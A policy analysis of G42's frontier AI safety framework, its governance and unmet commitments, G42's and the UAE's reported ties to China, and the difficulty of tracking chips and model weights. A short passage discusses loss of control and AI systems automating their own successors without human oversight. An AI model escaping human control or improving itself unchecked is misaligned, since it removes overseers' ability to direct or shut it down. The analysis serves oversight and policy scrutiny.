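G42 set two capability thresholds, which METR quotes in its December 2025 comparison. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating some of the work. It also crosses this threshold if it could help design new weapons capable of much greater damage. A model crosses the offensive cybersecurity threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage, whether or not the target is secured.

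G42's biological threshold is conventional. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, most frameworks use slight variations on the same test, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. G42 also wrote that it needs to develop safeguards for biological design tools, a more specialised kind of AI on which there is less safety research.

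When a model becomes more dangerous, G42 is supposed to strengthen two sets of safeguards. Deployment mitigation levels limit what users can do with the model, and security mitigation levels protect its weights and other sensitive data from theft. G42 summarises them on its website:

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant risk, so open release is possible |
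| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and release in stages | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

The summary barely defines level 4, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether G42 had reached that level. The deployment safeguards are for products G42 releases externally, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). They might not cover a model that G42 used only internally, though its weights would still need protection.

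G42 put a Frontier AI Governance Board in charge of compliance and incidents. Its four members all worked for G42: Andrew Jackson, then the chief responsible AI officer, who led the board; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, G42's AI products company, so he might have had to rule on its models. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reports that Edelman also attends meetings of G42's board of directors, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. A governance board like this can catch careless work by engineers, but it is badly placed to resist Sheikh Tahnoun.

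METR credits G42 with setting conditions for halting both the deployment and the development of a model. In its press release, G42 described a milder response of adding safeguards, changing the system's behaviour or limiting deployment.

G42 planned to implement the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up governance and basic security and define dangerous capabilities. Over the next six months, it would expand safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It would keep improving them after the first year.

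### One model taken through the procedure

Suppose G42 trains a large model to help drug companies plan laboratory work. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the reviews the model would have to pass.

The developers assess a model's risks before training begins. For a frontier model, their assessment goes to the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, which seems to have taken over the governance board's work. If the committee finds the risk too high and the developers cannot reduce it, the project ends.

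Suppose the committee lets it continue. Partway through training, testers recruit volunteers who have taken one introductory biology course. With the model's help, the volunteers can work out most of the steps for producing a dangerous pathogen, while a similar group with only a search engine cannot, so the model has crossed the biological threshold.

G42 now has to strengthen both kinds of safeguard. If it assigns the model to level 3, it has to encrypt the weights and make sure no employee can open them alone. It also has to attack the model with hostile prompts, fix the weaknesses and release it in stages. A separate team tests the model, and the review committees have to approve it before launch.

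If the safeguards are not ready in time, the halting conditions require G42 to postpone the launch and possibly to stop training.

It is much less clear who at G42 would make that decision. According to the transparency report, the committees have to sign off on a frontier model, but the Responsible AI Team is responsible for approving projects. An executive council that gets its authority from the chief executive oversees the committees and the team. Business leaders can also ask for exceptions to G42's general responsible AI policy, and G42 does not say whether they could get one for a model that had crossed a threshold.

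If a drug company was waiting for the model and the chief executive wanted to release it, the committee would have to refuse the person who gives its superiors their authority. G42 appears to have no duty to tell anyone outside the company that the model had crossed the threshold. The public might learn of it from the next transparency report, if G42 chose to include it.

### What METR's comparison shows

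G42's framework contains all nine elements METR looks for in safety policies. Among the other eleven companies, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have policies that contain all nine. Amazon's policy, for example, has no conditions for halting development.

METR's table records whether a policy addresses a subject, which helps identify gaps but shows little about how strict the policy is. It credits both xAI and G42 with capability thresholds. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. G42's cyber threshold depends on the words "powerful" and "critical damage", so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model with the same test results had crossed it.

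The table also cannot show whether a company follows its policy. METR found all nine elements in G42's framework in March 2025, a month after G42 published it, when the company had barely started the first phase.

The framework's clearest weakness is that it covers only two dangers, which METR lists as biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Meta's policy is nearly as narrow but includes chemical weapons, and several other companies' policies also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. G42's omission of chemical risks is odd because it launched an "X-Risks Leaderboard" with the framework to measure models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The company apparently considered chemical risks worth measuring but set no threshold for acting on the results.

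Six of the twelve policies (those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI) cover AI that automates AI research. Unlike a model that helps a criminal, a model that speeds up AI development could produce other dangerous models before anyone had tested them. xAI and Naver cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and Google DeepMind covers the related problem of misalignment. G42 has no threshold for any of these risks.

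G42 claims in both its press release and its transparency report that its framework sets clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". But the framework, as METR quotes it, has none, and G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. G42 does not appear to have added them since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published documents, recorded updates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by December 2025 but none for G42.

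The lack of a threshold for automated AI research in G42's framework was easier to defend in February 2025, when the company was not building frontier models and so was unlikely to be the first to automate AI research. But G42 can now buy an unlimited number of advanced chips, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, seems to think the danger has arrived. In December 2026 he told the GITEX technology conference in Dubai that AI models were designing their successors without human intervention, and concluded that human oversight was more vital than ever, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *G42 Üst Yöneticisi Xiao*. If he believes this, such a threshold is the most obvious addition to his company's framework.

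### How the framework scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the strength of the commitments that METR only records. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

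| | G42 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. All the scores are low partly because the researchers set a standard that no AI company yet meets. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would score only 54%.

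G42 owes its high rank mostly to governance, where it came second. Without the governance criteria, its average would be about 20% and it would fall to fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta as well. Scores based on documents are also least reliable for governance, because a company can earn credit by describing committees and audits before they exist. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks at face value, acknowledge the general problem of relying on documents and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results.

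G42 scored higher than most companies for explaining why it left some risks out, though only three companies scored above 10% on this measure. Like every other company, it scored almost nothing for finding kinds of risk that nobody had anticipated.

The researchers all did the study at SaferAI, a research organisation that also helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous. METR also advised G42 on the framework, so the two most detailed public comparisons come from organisations that helped draft one of the documents they compare. METR's table is less vulnerable to bias because it mostly records whether a passage is present and quotes it. Even if SaferAI's score for G42 were five points too high, G42 would still be about average for the twelve companies.

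### What G42 promised and what it published

The table below counts the three phases from the day G42 published the framework.

| Promise | Due | Published by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance board | February 2025 | Four names in February 2025, then a committee with unnamed members |
| Phase 1: governance, basic security, definitions of capabilities | August 2025 | A description of the committees and policies, but no proof of the security level |
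| Annual transparency report | First within a year | 7 October 2025 |
| Phase 2: wider safeguards, red-teaming, monitoring | February 2026 | A general account of testing, but no results against the thresholds |
| Annual external review | First by February 2026 | None known |
| Second transparency report | October 2026 | None known |
| Phase 3: continuous improvement, outside collaboration | From February 2026 | An agreement with Credo AI, but no known revision of the framework |

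The external review is the most important missing item, because it was supposed to let someone outside G42 check the rest. G42 promised an annual review in February 2025. Eight months later, the company still wrote in its transparency report that "we will conduct annual external governance audits". G42's *Publications* page listed no review in February 2026, when the first one was due, and none seems to have appeared since. G42 may have commissioned a review and kept it private, in which case its managers may have learned from it but foreign governments have not.

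The transparency report did appear on time, and it has more detail than a press release. According to the report, G42 trained 92% of its full-time employees in the basics of AI risk and ethics, and it has an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. The report also describes separate risk assessments before G42 develops AI, deploys it, or buys it from someone else. These are sensible procedures for a company that sells AI to hospitals and energy companies.

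However, G42 had promised a report with "key safety insights and risk assessments", and this one contains very little about the dangers the framework covers. It gives no biological or cyber test results for any model and does not state whether any has come close to a threshold. The evaluation tools it describes at length are MEDIC, for medical models, and AraGen, for the quality of Arabic text. It does not mention the X-Risks Leaderboard, which G42 had launched eight months earlier to put the framework into practice.

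Several parts of the system were unfinished when G42 wrote the report. The company was still adding safety information to its model cards and introducing procedures for reporting incidents. The executive council, the highest body in the system, was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much. The phase in which G42 was supposed to set up its governance had ended two months earlier.

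The change from a board to a committee also made G42 less accountable. The board's four members were known in February 2025, so officials in Washington knew whom to ask about a dangerous model. The October report names no committee members. By February 2026, Jackson had become group chief AI officer and Fabrice Ciais was vice president for responsible AI, according to a company release carried by Mid-East.Info (2026). It is unclear whether either man sits on the committee.

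### G42's case for itself

G42 can fairly reply that it has done more than it had to. No American or Emirati official is known to have made the framework a condition of access to chips. G42 also asked for help from METR and SaferAI, which regularly point out weaknesses in companies' safety policies. Six other companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues did their research. They included Mistral AI, a French developer, and MiniMax, the Chinese company that made the base model for humain-m3.

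G42 also scored higher in SaferAI's study than most of the eight American companies that BIS approved for licence-free access in the UAE. It beat Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each) and xAI (16%). Only OpenAI scored higher, while Apple and Oracle had not published frameworks. An Emirati official could reasonably object if Washington worried more about G42's safety policy than about xAI's.

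A written safety policy is only part of the evidence. American developers work under more outside scrutiny, and California law allows penalties for large developers that break their own frameworks. G42 depends more on voluntary disclosure, so the lack of an external review matters more in its case. Still, the American companies' low scores are a good reason to doubt that an American partner automatically makes a project safer.

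G42 also points to its work outside the company. It founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum with Credo AI, an American company that sells software for managing AI risks, to promote responsible AI in developing countries. The company release also mentions a Responsible AI Compendium, which was not in the publications list on G42's website that month. These projects may do some good, but none replaces a test of G42's own models by an outsider who is free to publish the results.

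### Models the framework may not cover

Abu Dhabi's best-known AI models come from several institutions, and G42's framework does not bind all of them.

Jais, an Arabic language model, is the simplest case. The framework should apply to it because G42 describes work on the model in the transparency report, including the addition of 14 billion Arabic tokens. Jais may well be too weak to come near either threshold, but G42 has published no result confirming this.

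It is less clear whether G42's framework covers K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025. The university and G42 developed and announced it together. If G42 considers K2 Think its own model, the committee should have reviewed it, but if G42 sees itself as a partner that provided money and computing power, the university could release the model under its own rules. The transparency report, published a month after K2 Think, does not mention it.

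G42's framework does not cover Falcon, which is developed by the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute is an Abu Dhabi government research centre that signed the Seoul commitments separately, and Stelling and colleagues list it among the signatories that had not published a framework. G42's policy therefore cannot be treated as a policy for the Emirates as a whole, or even for institutions in the same city that the same government funds.

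The developers of K2 Think and Falcon let anyone download the weights, which makes testing before release especially important. G42's prompt filters and live monitoring work only when G42 runs the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without them, and nobody can recall the copies. The framework allows open release only where G42 sees no significant security risk, which is a good rule if G42 assesses that risk rigorously.

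G42 seems likely to support more such releases. It joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Xiao as saying that "frontier open models are essential". Open models can help researchers find security flaws and can keep small countries from depending on a few American companies. But a frontier open model is also the kind most likely to cross one of G42's thresholds, and the framework would then require protections that rule out publishing the weights.

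### Whose rules apply in an Emirati data centre?

Much of the computing power in Abu Dhabi will run models that G42 did not develop. G42's framework covers only how the company develops and releases its own models, so it matters who develops the others.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to its models at Stargate UAE and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI should therefore test for automated AI research even though G42 does not. But this protection depends on the quality of each developer's policy. xAI can bring chips into the UAE on the same terms as OpenAI, and it scored only 5% for its plans to treat risks.

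The division of work is often more complicated than one developer and one host. In November 2026, ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, signed an agreement with G42 and OpenAI. G42's company Inception 42 will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data, CNN Business Arabic reports. OpenAI is responsible for testing the models' general capabilities, but it may know much less about what they can do once Inception 42 has given them access to ADNOC's internal information and possibly its software.

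G42 asks outside suppliers more than forty questions before it buys their AI, and its committees can reject a product if they don't have enough information about its risks. The example questions it gives cover legal compliance, training data, privacy and bias, but not biological or cyber tests, so G42 may be relying on OpenAI for those. It also passes some obligations on to customers who receive its models, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine.

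These procedures cover AI that G42 buys or sells, but not models that tenants bring and run on rented chips. Suppose a company with no safety framework rents several thousand chips from Core42, downloads an open model and retrains it for cyberattacks. The original developer tested the model before it was retrained, and the tenant has made no safety commitments. G42's thresholds do not clearly apply, because G42 did not build the retrained model. An American export condition on the customer's nationality would not prevent this if the customer was from a permitted country.

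G42 is better placed than anyone else to close this gap. It says it already monitors for very large training runs. It could contractually require the customers behind them to have a safety framework and show the test results before release. That would extend its safety work to the computing power it rents out, while adding little burden for customers with ordinary workloads. G42 has not announced such a rule.

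The Emirati state would be the hardest customer to regulate. Abu Dhabi's government has already introduced a system with OpenAI that turns government policies into rules a machine can check. The system runs on chips inside the country. The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026) based its account on the official announcement. OpenAI can at least set terms for how the government uses its models.

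In September 2026, Core42 and the UAE Cyber Security Council agreed to develop a cloud for secret and top-secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). If an agency trained its own model there, secrecy could keep out foreign developers and independent assessors. G42 would then be the only company able to object, and the agency could take the matter to G42's chairman, who is also the UAE's national security adviser.

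## Chinese ties: what the record shows

G42's safety framework covers what its models can do. American officials have worried more about who else might get the technology, above all the Chinese military. The public evidence on this varies a lot in quality. A formal finding by a government agency is the strongest evidence, because officials have to justify it. Company statements and congressional letters have named authors, who may be repeating a newspaper report. Press reports based on unnamed officials are harder to check, and conclusions drawn from a shared owner or an executive's former employer are weaker still.

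Shareholdings are also limited evidence of a company's dealings with China. G42 could own shares in a Chinese company without ever sending it a chip, and it could keep up the relationship after selling them. No American agency appears to have publicly found that G42 or Humain passed controlled chips to a Chinese user.

### G42's Huawei equipment

Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions, helped G42 build its infrastructure, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a Senate Banking Democrats' staff report based largely on press articles. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American security officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence about G42's links to China. The officials feared that China was using the relationship to spy on the United States, according to Fortune's summary of the story (2023).

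G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, replied that safeguards protected the company's data (The Circuit, *G42 CEO hits back at allegations UAE's AI alliances expose it to*, 2023). He also admitted that he had not finished the article (Gordon, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, 2023). The next month he told the Financial Times that G42 would switch to American hardware because "we cannot work with both sides".

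The Wall Street Journal made the negotiations behind that pledge public in July 2026. *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, a summary by the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, gives the sequence of events. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in the spring of 2023 that the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June, American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42's break with its Chinese partners, and he agreed. G42 eventually got rid of Huawei equipment worth $150 million.

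After another visit, Estevez concluded that G42 was keeping its promises. Other officials doubted it, so the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment, and the agency sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi. Xiao offered the Americans access to G42's data centres and employees. When intelligence contradicted something Xiao had promised, Gannon quietly told him or Emirati officials, and the problem soon disappeared.

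G42's record in this episode is mixed. The company replaced expensive equipment and fixed faults quickly, but some of its assurances were wrong, and it corrected them after the Americans had found out. Because American officials told G42 what they knew, they couldn't see whether it would have corrected itself, and they may have shown it what they could detect. The Jerusalem Post reports that Gannon became one way the Emiratis learned what Washington expected. He was therefore helping the company he had come to assess. According to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*, he has since left the CIA and now connects American companies with Emirati officials.

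If the independent audit took place, its results are not public. The best public confirmation comes from Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. He told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its China ties, TNW reports. Outsiders cannot tell what the due diligence covered. In July, Just Security still suggested that G42's reported ties to Huawei might explain the State Department's caution about sending sensitive technology to the UAE.

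### What G42 sold, and who took it over

G42 dates its shift from Chinese to American partners earlier than its critics do. In its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter*, the company claims that since 2022 it has followed a strategy of aligning with American partners and not engaging with Chinese companies "in the field of advanced technologies". That is hard to reconcile with its investments. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports that in 2022 G42 launched the 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund headquartered in Shanghai and led by a former head of strategic investments at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The claim might still be true if G42 meant only its purchases of new technology.

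| Chinese tie | Reported change | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment worth $150 million | Removed, around the time of Microsoft's investment in April 2024 | Favourable judgements by Estevez and Helberg, but no published audit |
| Shares in Chinese companies, including $100 million in ByteDance, TikTok's parent | All sold by February 2024 | None published |
| 42XFund, with stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com | Management passed to another Abu Dhabi fund by July 2024 | Unnamed sources only |

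Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, was G42's leading critic in Congress. But he welcomed the reported share sales, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

Five months later, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) identified the new manager of the 42XFund as Lunate, a unit of International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Royal Group, the sheikh's private investment firm, is the majority owner of International Holding Company and the parent of G42. The sales looked less complete because the fund had stayed under G42's owner. G42 referred questions to the fund, whose representatives did not respond.

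It is unclear whether this broke a promise, because G42's agreement with the Biden administration was secret. If the aim was to stop G42's managers from having a financial interest in Chinese companies, moving the fund may have been enough. But the person with the most power over G42 would still lose money if Beijing turned against his investments. That may give China some leverage over him, though shares in ByteDance alone would not give ByteDance access to G42's chips.

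Washington has allowed at least one deal of this kind. In January 2026 MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, took a 15% stake in TikTok's American business as part of a sale that Congress had forced on ByteDance. The deal required US government approval, though Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee criticise it.

### The request for a blacklisting

Gallagher set out his case against G42 in a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) to Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, dated 3 January 2024. He asked her to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send American goods, often including goods that other buyers can receive without one. Being listed could ruin a company that depends on American chips.

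Gallagher accused G42 of working extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He cited its active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company that had run a large Covid testing project with G42. He feared that G42's computing power would help BGI analyse data it had collected from Americans. BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023, citing a risk that their genetic data could contribute to surveillance by the Chinese government.

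Gallagher wrote the letter to request an investigation. He relied partly on newspaper articles and partly on documents that the committee had seen but did not publish with the letter. His evidence on BGI's listing is solid because it is based on a BIS decision. Other parts of the letter describe only indirect connections. For example, he pointed out that Xiao and a computer scientist both held senior posts at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and that the scientist had founded an American AI company in which China's Tencent had invested. These connections may be a reason to ask questions, but they do not show that anyone transferred technology.

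G42 "categorically" denied the allegations in the article and the letter. It acknowledged having had some Chinese partners and called such partnerships standard practice among global technology companies. That explanation answers the charge of having ties but does not address what, if anything, G42 gave those partners.

Gallagher wanted an explanation by 2 February 2024 if the Commerce Department decided against listing any of the companies. The department's reply, if there was one, has apparently not been published. In July, John Moolenaar, who succeeded Gallagher, and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), wrote to the White House that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, some of which were working to evade American export controls. They did not name the entities. They also asked the National Intelligence Council, which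 coordinates the judgements of American intelligence agencies, to assess G42's links to the Chinese state.

Such an assessment would have been far better evidence than the letters, but no public version seems to exist. Three weeks later, G42 promised to work with its partners "to comply with the highest global standards", according to Reuters' *UAE-based G42 working with US to meet AI standards amid China concerns* (2024). It was the company's first comment since the UAE cancelled meetings between G42 and congressional staff.

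Later official decisions favoured G42. In March 2025 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, cleared G42's stake in the American chipmaker Cerebras. BIS approved G42 by name in July 2026. Both bodies could draw on secret intelligence, so their decisions are some evidence in G42's favour, but neither published what it had found about the company's ties to China.

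### The missile allegation

The most serious allegation is that G42 technology reached Huawei and then helped the Chinese military improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the article, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimise a missile's flight. American officials believed it would give Chinese fighter pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

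G42 rejected these as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources with questionable motives. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand in the* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described G42's involvement as unconfirmed. The institute still urged the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The Commerce Department approved G42's 35,000 chips less than four weeks after the story appeared.

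The Financial Times' sources did not establish that G42 knew the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law. Senate Banking Democrats write that G42 provided "U.S. technology", but they cite the same Financial Times article, and Middle East Eye's summary of it does not describe the technology as American. If the technology was Emirati, American export controls might not have covered it.

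The reported transfer happened before G42's public break with China in December 2023, so even if the report is accurate, it cannot show how the company has behaved since. It would show that a commercial partner in China can pass technology to the military without the original supplier's knowledge, and that a supplier that doesn't ask where its technology will end up can do great harm without breaking the law, even if it has good intentions.

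### The UAE's own relations with China

G42's break with China did not bind the Emirati state. President Sheikh Mohamed travelled to Beijing in May 2024, a month after the Microsoft deal, and discussed cooperation on AI with President Xi Jinping, as McCaul and Moolenaar pointed out. The two countries' air forces held their first joint exercise in 2023, in China's Xinjiang region.

The Biden administration suspected that a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi had a military purpose, and in 2021 it pressed the UAE to stop work there. Emirati officials denied that the facility was military. According to Middle East Eye, intelligence documents leaked on Discord in 2023 suggested that construction was continuing. These documents are better evidence than an anonymous quotation because they record what analysts thought at the time, but the analysts could have been wrong about the port's purpose.

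Chinese equipment also remains in the wider economy. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and supplying telecom networks in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain, and that this infrastructure is still operating. G42 can therefore remove every Huawei device from its own buildings and still send data over networks that use Huawei equipment. Encryption can protect the content of that data, but it does not always hide who is communicating with whom.

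These ties show that the UAE has not joined an American bloc against China, but they are not evidence that China has gained access to American chips. They matter mainly because, if Beijing pressed for a favour involving an Emirati data centre, it would be asking a government with which it has military and commercial relations.

### Emirati companies on the Entity List

The official findings against companies in the UAE are firmer, but the most recent known cases concern Iran and Russia rather than China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (September 2025) named 32 entities, including 23 in China and two in the UAE. BIS found that HAS General Trading had exported, or tried to export, controlled American goods to Iran and Russia through the UAE. It listed Smart Mail Services under both Iran and the UAE for helping a smuggling network. The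 US Treasury had already sanctioned the network's leader for supporting an arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, votes on additions to the list. To add a company, the committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction but much higher than the one for a congressional letter.

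The two cases show that smugglers have used Emirati trading companies to get around American controls. BIS did not accuse the Emirati government or G42 of involvement. Small traders are a poor guide to the risks at Stargate UAE, where racks of chips are heavy, conspicuous and of little use without specialised power and cooling. The cases are more relevant to smaller shipments and spare parts. They are also relevant to BIS's description of the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, which can be accurate even if the country has a serious smuggling problem.

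### MGX and DayOne

Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne* reported in 2026, citing unnamed sources, that MGX was working with an adviser on a possible deal for DayOne. DayOne is based in Singapore but began as the international business of GDS, a Shanghai data centre operator. It separated from GDS and took its present name in early 2025, and GDS kept a minority stake. It is unclear whether MGX's interest led to an agreement.

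A purchase could reduce Chinese ownership of DayOne if GDS was one of the sellers. DayOne's customers would be the greater concern. The company has built data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the countries where BIS added licence requirements in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion. MGX would take over contracts with any Chinese companies that rent space there, and BIS could ask about those customers when MGX next applies for a licence.

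### Saudi Arabia's Chinese suppliers

Much less is publicly known about Saudi Arabia's Chinese ties than about G42's, partly because Congress has not investigated Humain in the same way. The short public record is therefore weak evidence that the ties are harmless.

Chinese companies work openly in Saudi Arabia. The Week reports that they have particular influence in smart city projects such as NEOM, the new city that the crown prince has promoted. Alibaba entered the Saudi cloud market in 2022 through a joint venture whose partners included stc, a telecoms company. The Public Investment Fund owns Humain and a majority of stc. As in Abu Dhabi, one owner therefore has both a company that buys American chips and one that has worked with a Chinese technology group.

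Alibaba has since become a more awkward partner. A Financial Times headline in February 2026 read *US concludes Alibaba and BYD have links to Chinese military*, and Fortune reported in June that the Pentagon had accused Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military. The accusation concerns Alibaba's conduct in China. Nobody appears to have published evidence that Alibaba's staff or customers can access the machines Humain runs, which would be needed to conclude that the Chinese military can use a Saudi data centre.

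When a Saudi company downloads an open Chinese AI model, it receives technology from China and sends no American chips or secrets back. The model might contain hidden flaws or reflect Chinese censorship, but these are risks to the Saudi user. Humain went further when it commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax, because the two companies' engineers may have exchanged data, but the commission is not evidence that MiniMax used Humain's chips.

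Some members of Congress wanted rules that would make such distinctions less important. In January 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat, asked for strict limits on recipients' dealings with companies affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines Against Doing Business*, 2025). A broad ban on dealings would be easier to enforce than a ban on transferring technology, because contracts are easier to see than transfers of know-how. It might also have stopped Humain from hiring MiniMax. But it would punish harmless dealings, such as running a Chinese payroll system, as well as dangerous ones.

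### Why the Gulf states deal with both powers

Neither Gulf government accepts that buying American chips should mean giving up ties with China, a major buyer of their oil. In July 2026, Thani Al Zeyoudi, the UAE's foreign trade minister, dismissed the argument that chip sales to the Gulf open a route to China, according to TNW. A small state also has good reason to avoid depending on one supplier. American approvals arrived late, and G42's current permission expires in April 2027. Chinese open models are cheap and come without a licensing process. According to Just Security, the same motive is behind deals that involve neither the US nor China, such as MGX's support for a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral and Saudi Aramco's investment in the French quantum computing company Pasqal.

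Gulf officials could add that the United States also trades with China. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider H200 chip sales to Chinese buyers, so it would be odd to treat every Emirati or Saudi contract with a Chinese company as a sign of disloyalty.

The argument that refusing Gulf buyers would send them to China also had support under President Biden. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology adviser, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 as an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment in UAE AI*). Xiao made the argument more boldly in June 2024 at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate near Washington. He told American officials about the progress of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and warned that without G42's cooperation it could soon threaten American leadership. Some officials thought he was exaggerating, but seven months later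 DeepSeek's new model shocked Silicon Valley.

Xiao was right about DeepSeek, but its success is not evidence that chips in Abu Dhabi would slow it down. The record on Huawei supports the more modest argument that access to chips gave Washington real influence over G42, at least while the company was still waiting for most of the chips it wanted. G42 removed its Huawei equipment when American officials made access to chips conditional on doing so.

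## Checking that chips, computing time and model weights stay with permitted users

An inspector can walk through G42's data centres to check whether any Huawei equipment remains. It is harder to confirm that only permitted users have access to American chips. Someone might move the chips to another country, or a barred customer might use them remotely. A thief might also copy a model's weights without taking any hardware.

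| Failure | What should prevent it | Who can check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Inventories, inspections, location checks | BIS, the chipmaker, an outside auditor | A listed chip is missing or does not respond |
| Remote access by barred customers | Know-your-customer checks, the November 2026 licence requirement | The data centre operator, then BIS | A customer's use does not fit its business, or it has an undisclosed owner |
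| Theft of model weights | Encryption, limits on staff access and outgoing data | The developer and the site's operator | Unexplained outgoing data, or a copy of the model elsewhere |

### Counting the chips

Nobody can tell that a chip is missing without a list of the chips that should be there. BIS's 2024 programme for trusted data centres would have produced such lists, because it required operators to report twice a year and admit inspectors. The July 2026 rule does not require an inventory from G42.

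The rule does not give the locations of the chips either. BIS included an address column in its list of approved entities to help sellers identify them, but the Federal Register prints only "reserved" beside G42 and Core42. Purchasers and intermediaries do not need approval as long as the final recipient and all the end users have it. Such arrangements are ordinary commercial practice, but they let chips pass through several unlisted companies before reaching the final recipient.

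BIS may not know how many chips have arrived. A licence application states a quantity, and exporters declare shipments that leave the United States. But Nvidia's suppliers assemble many servers in Taiwan and Mexico, and these can go straight to Abu Dhabi without an American export declaration. BIS could probably work out the total from the companies' records, but it would have to ask for them.

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can visit buyers and compare what they have with what they ordered. BIS's officers abroad usually cover several countries, and chips are a small part of their work. The UAE officer also has to monitor trade in military equipment, missile technology, and chemical, biological and nuclear goods. The July rule probably added to that work by letting approved entities receive many more of these goods without individual licences.

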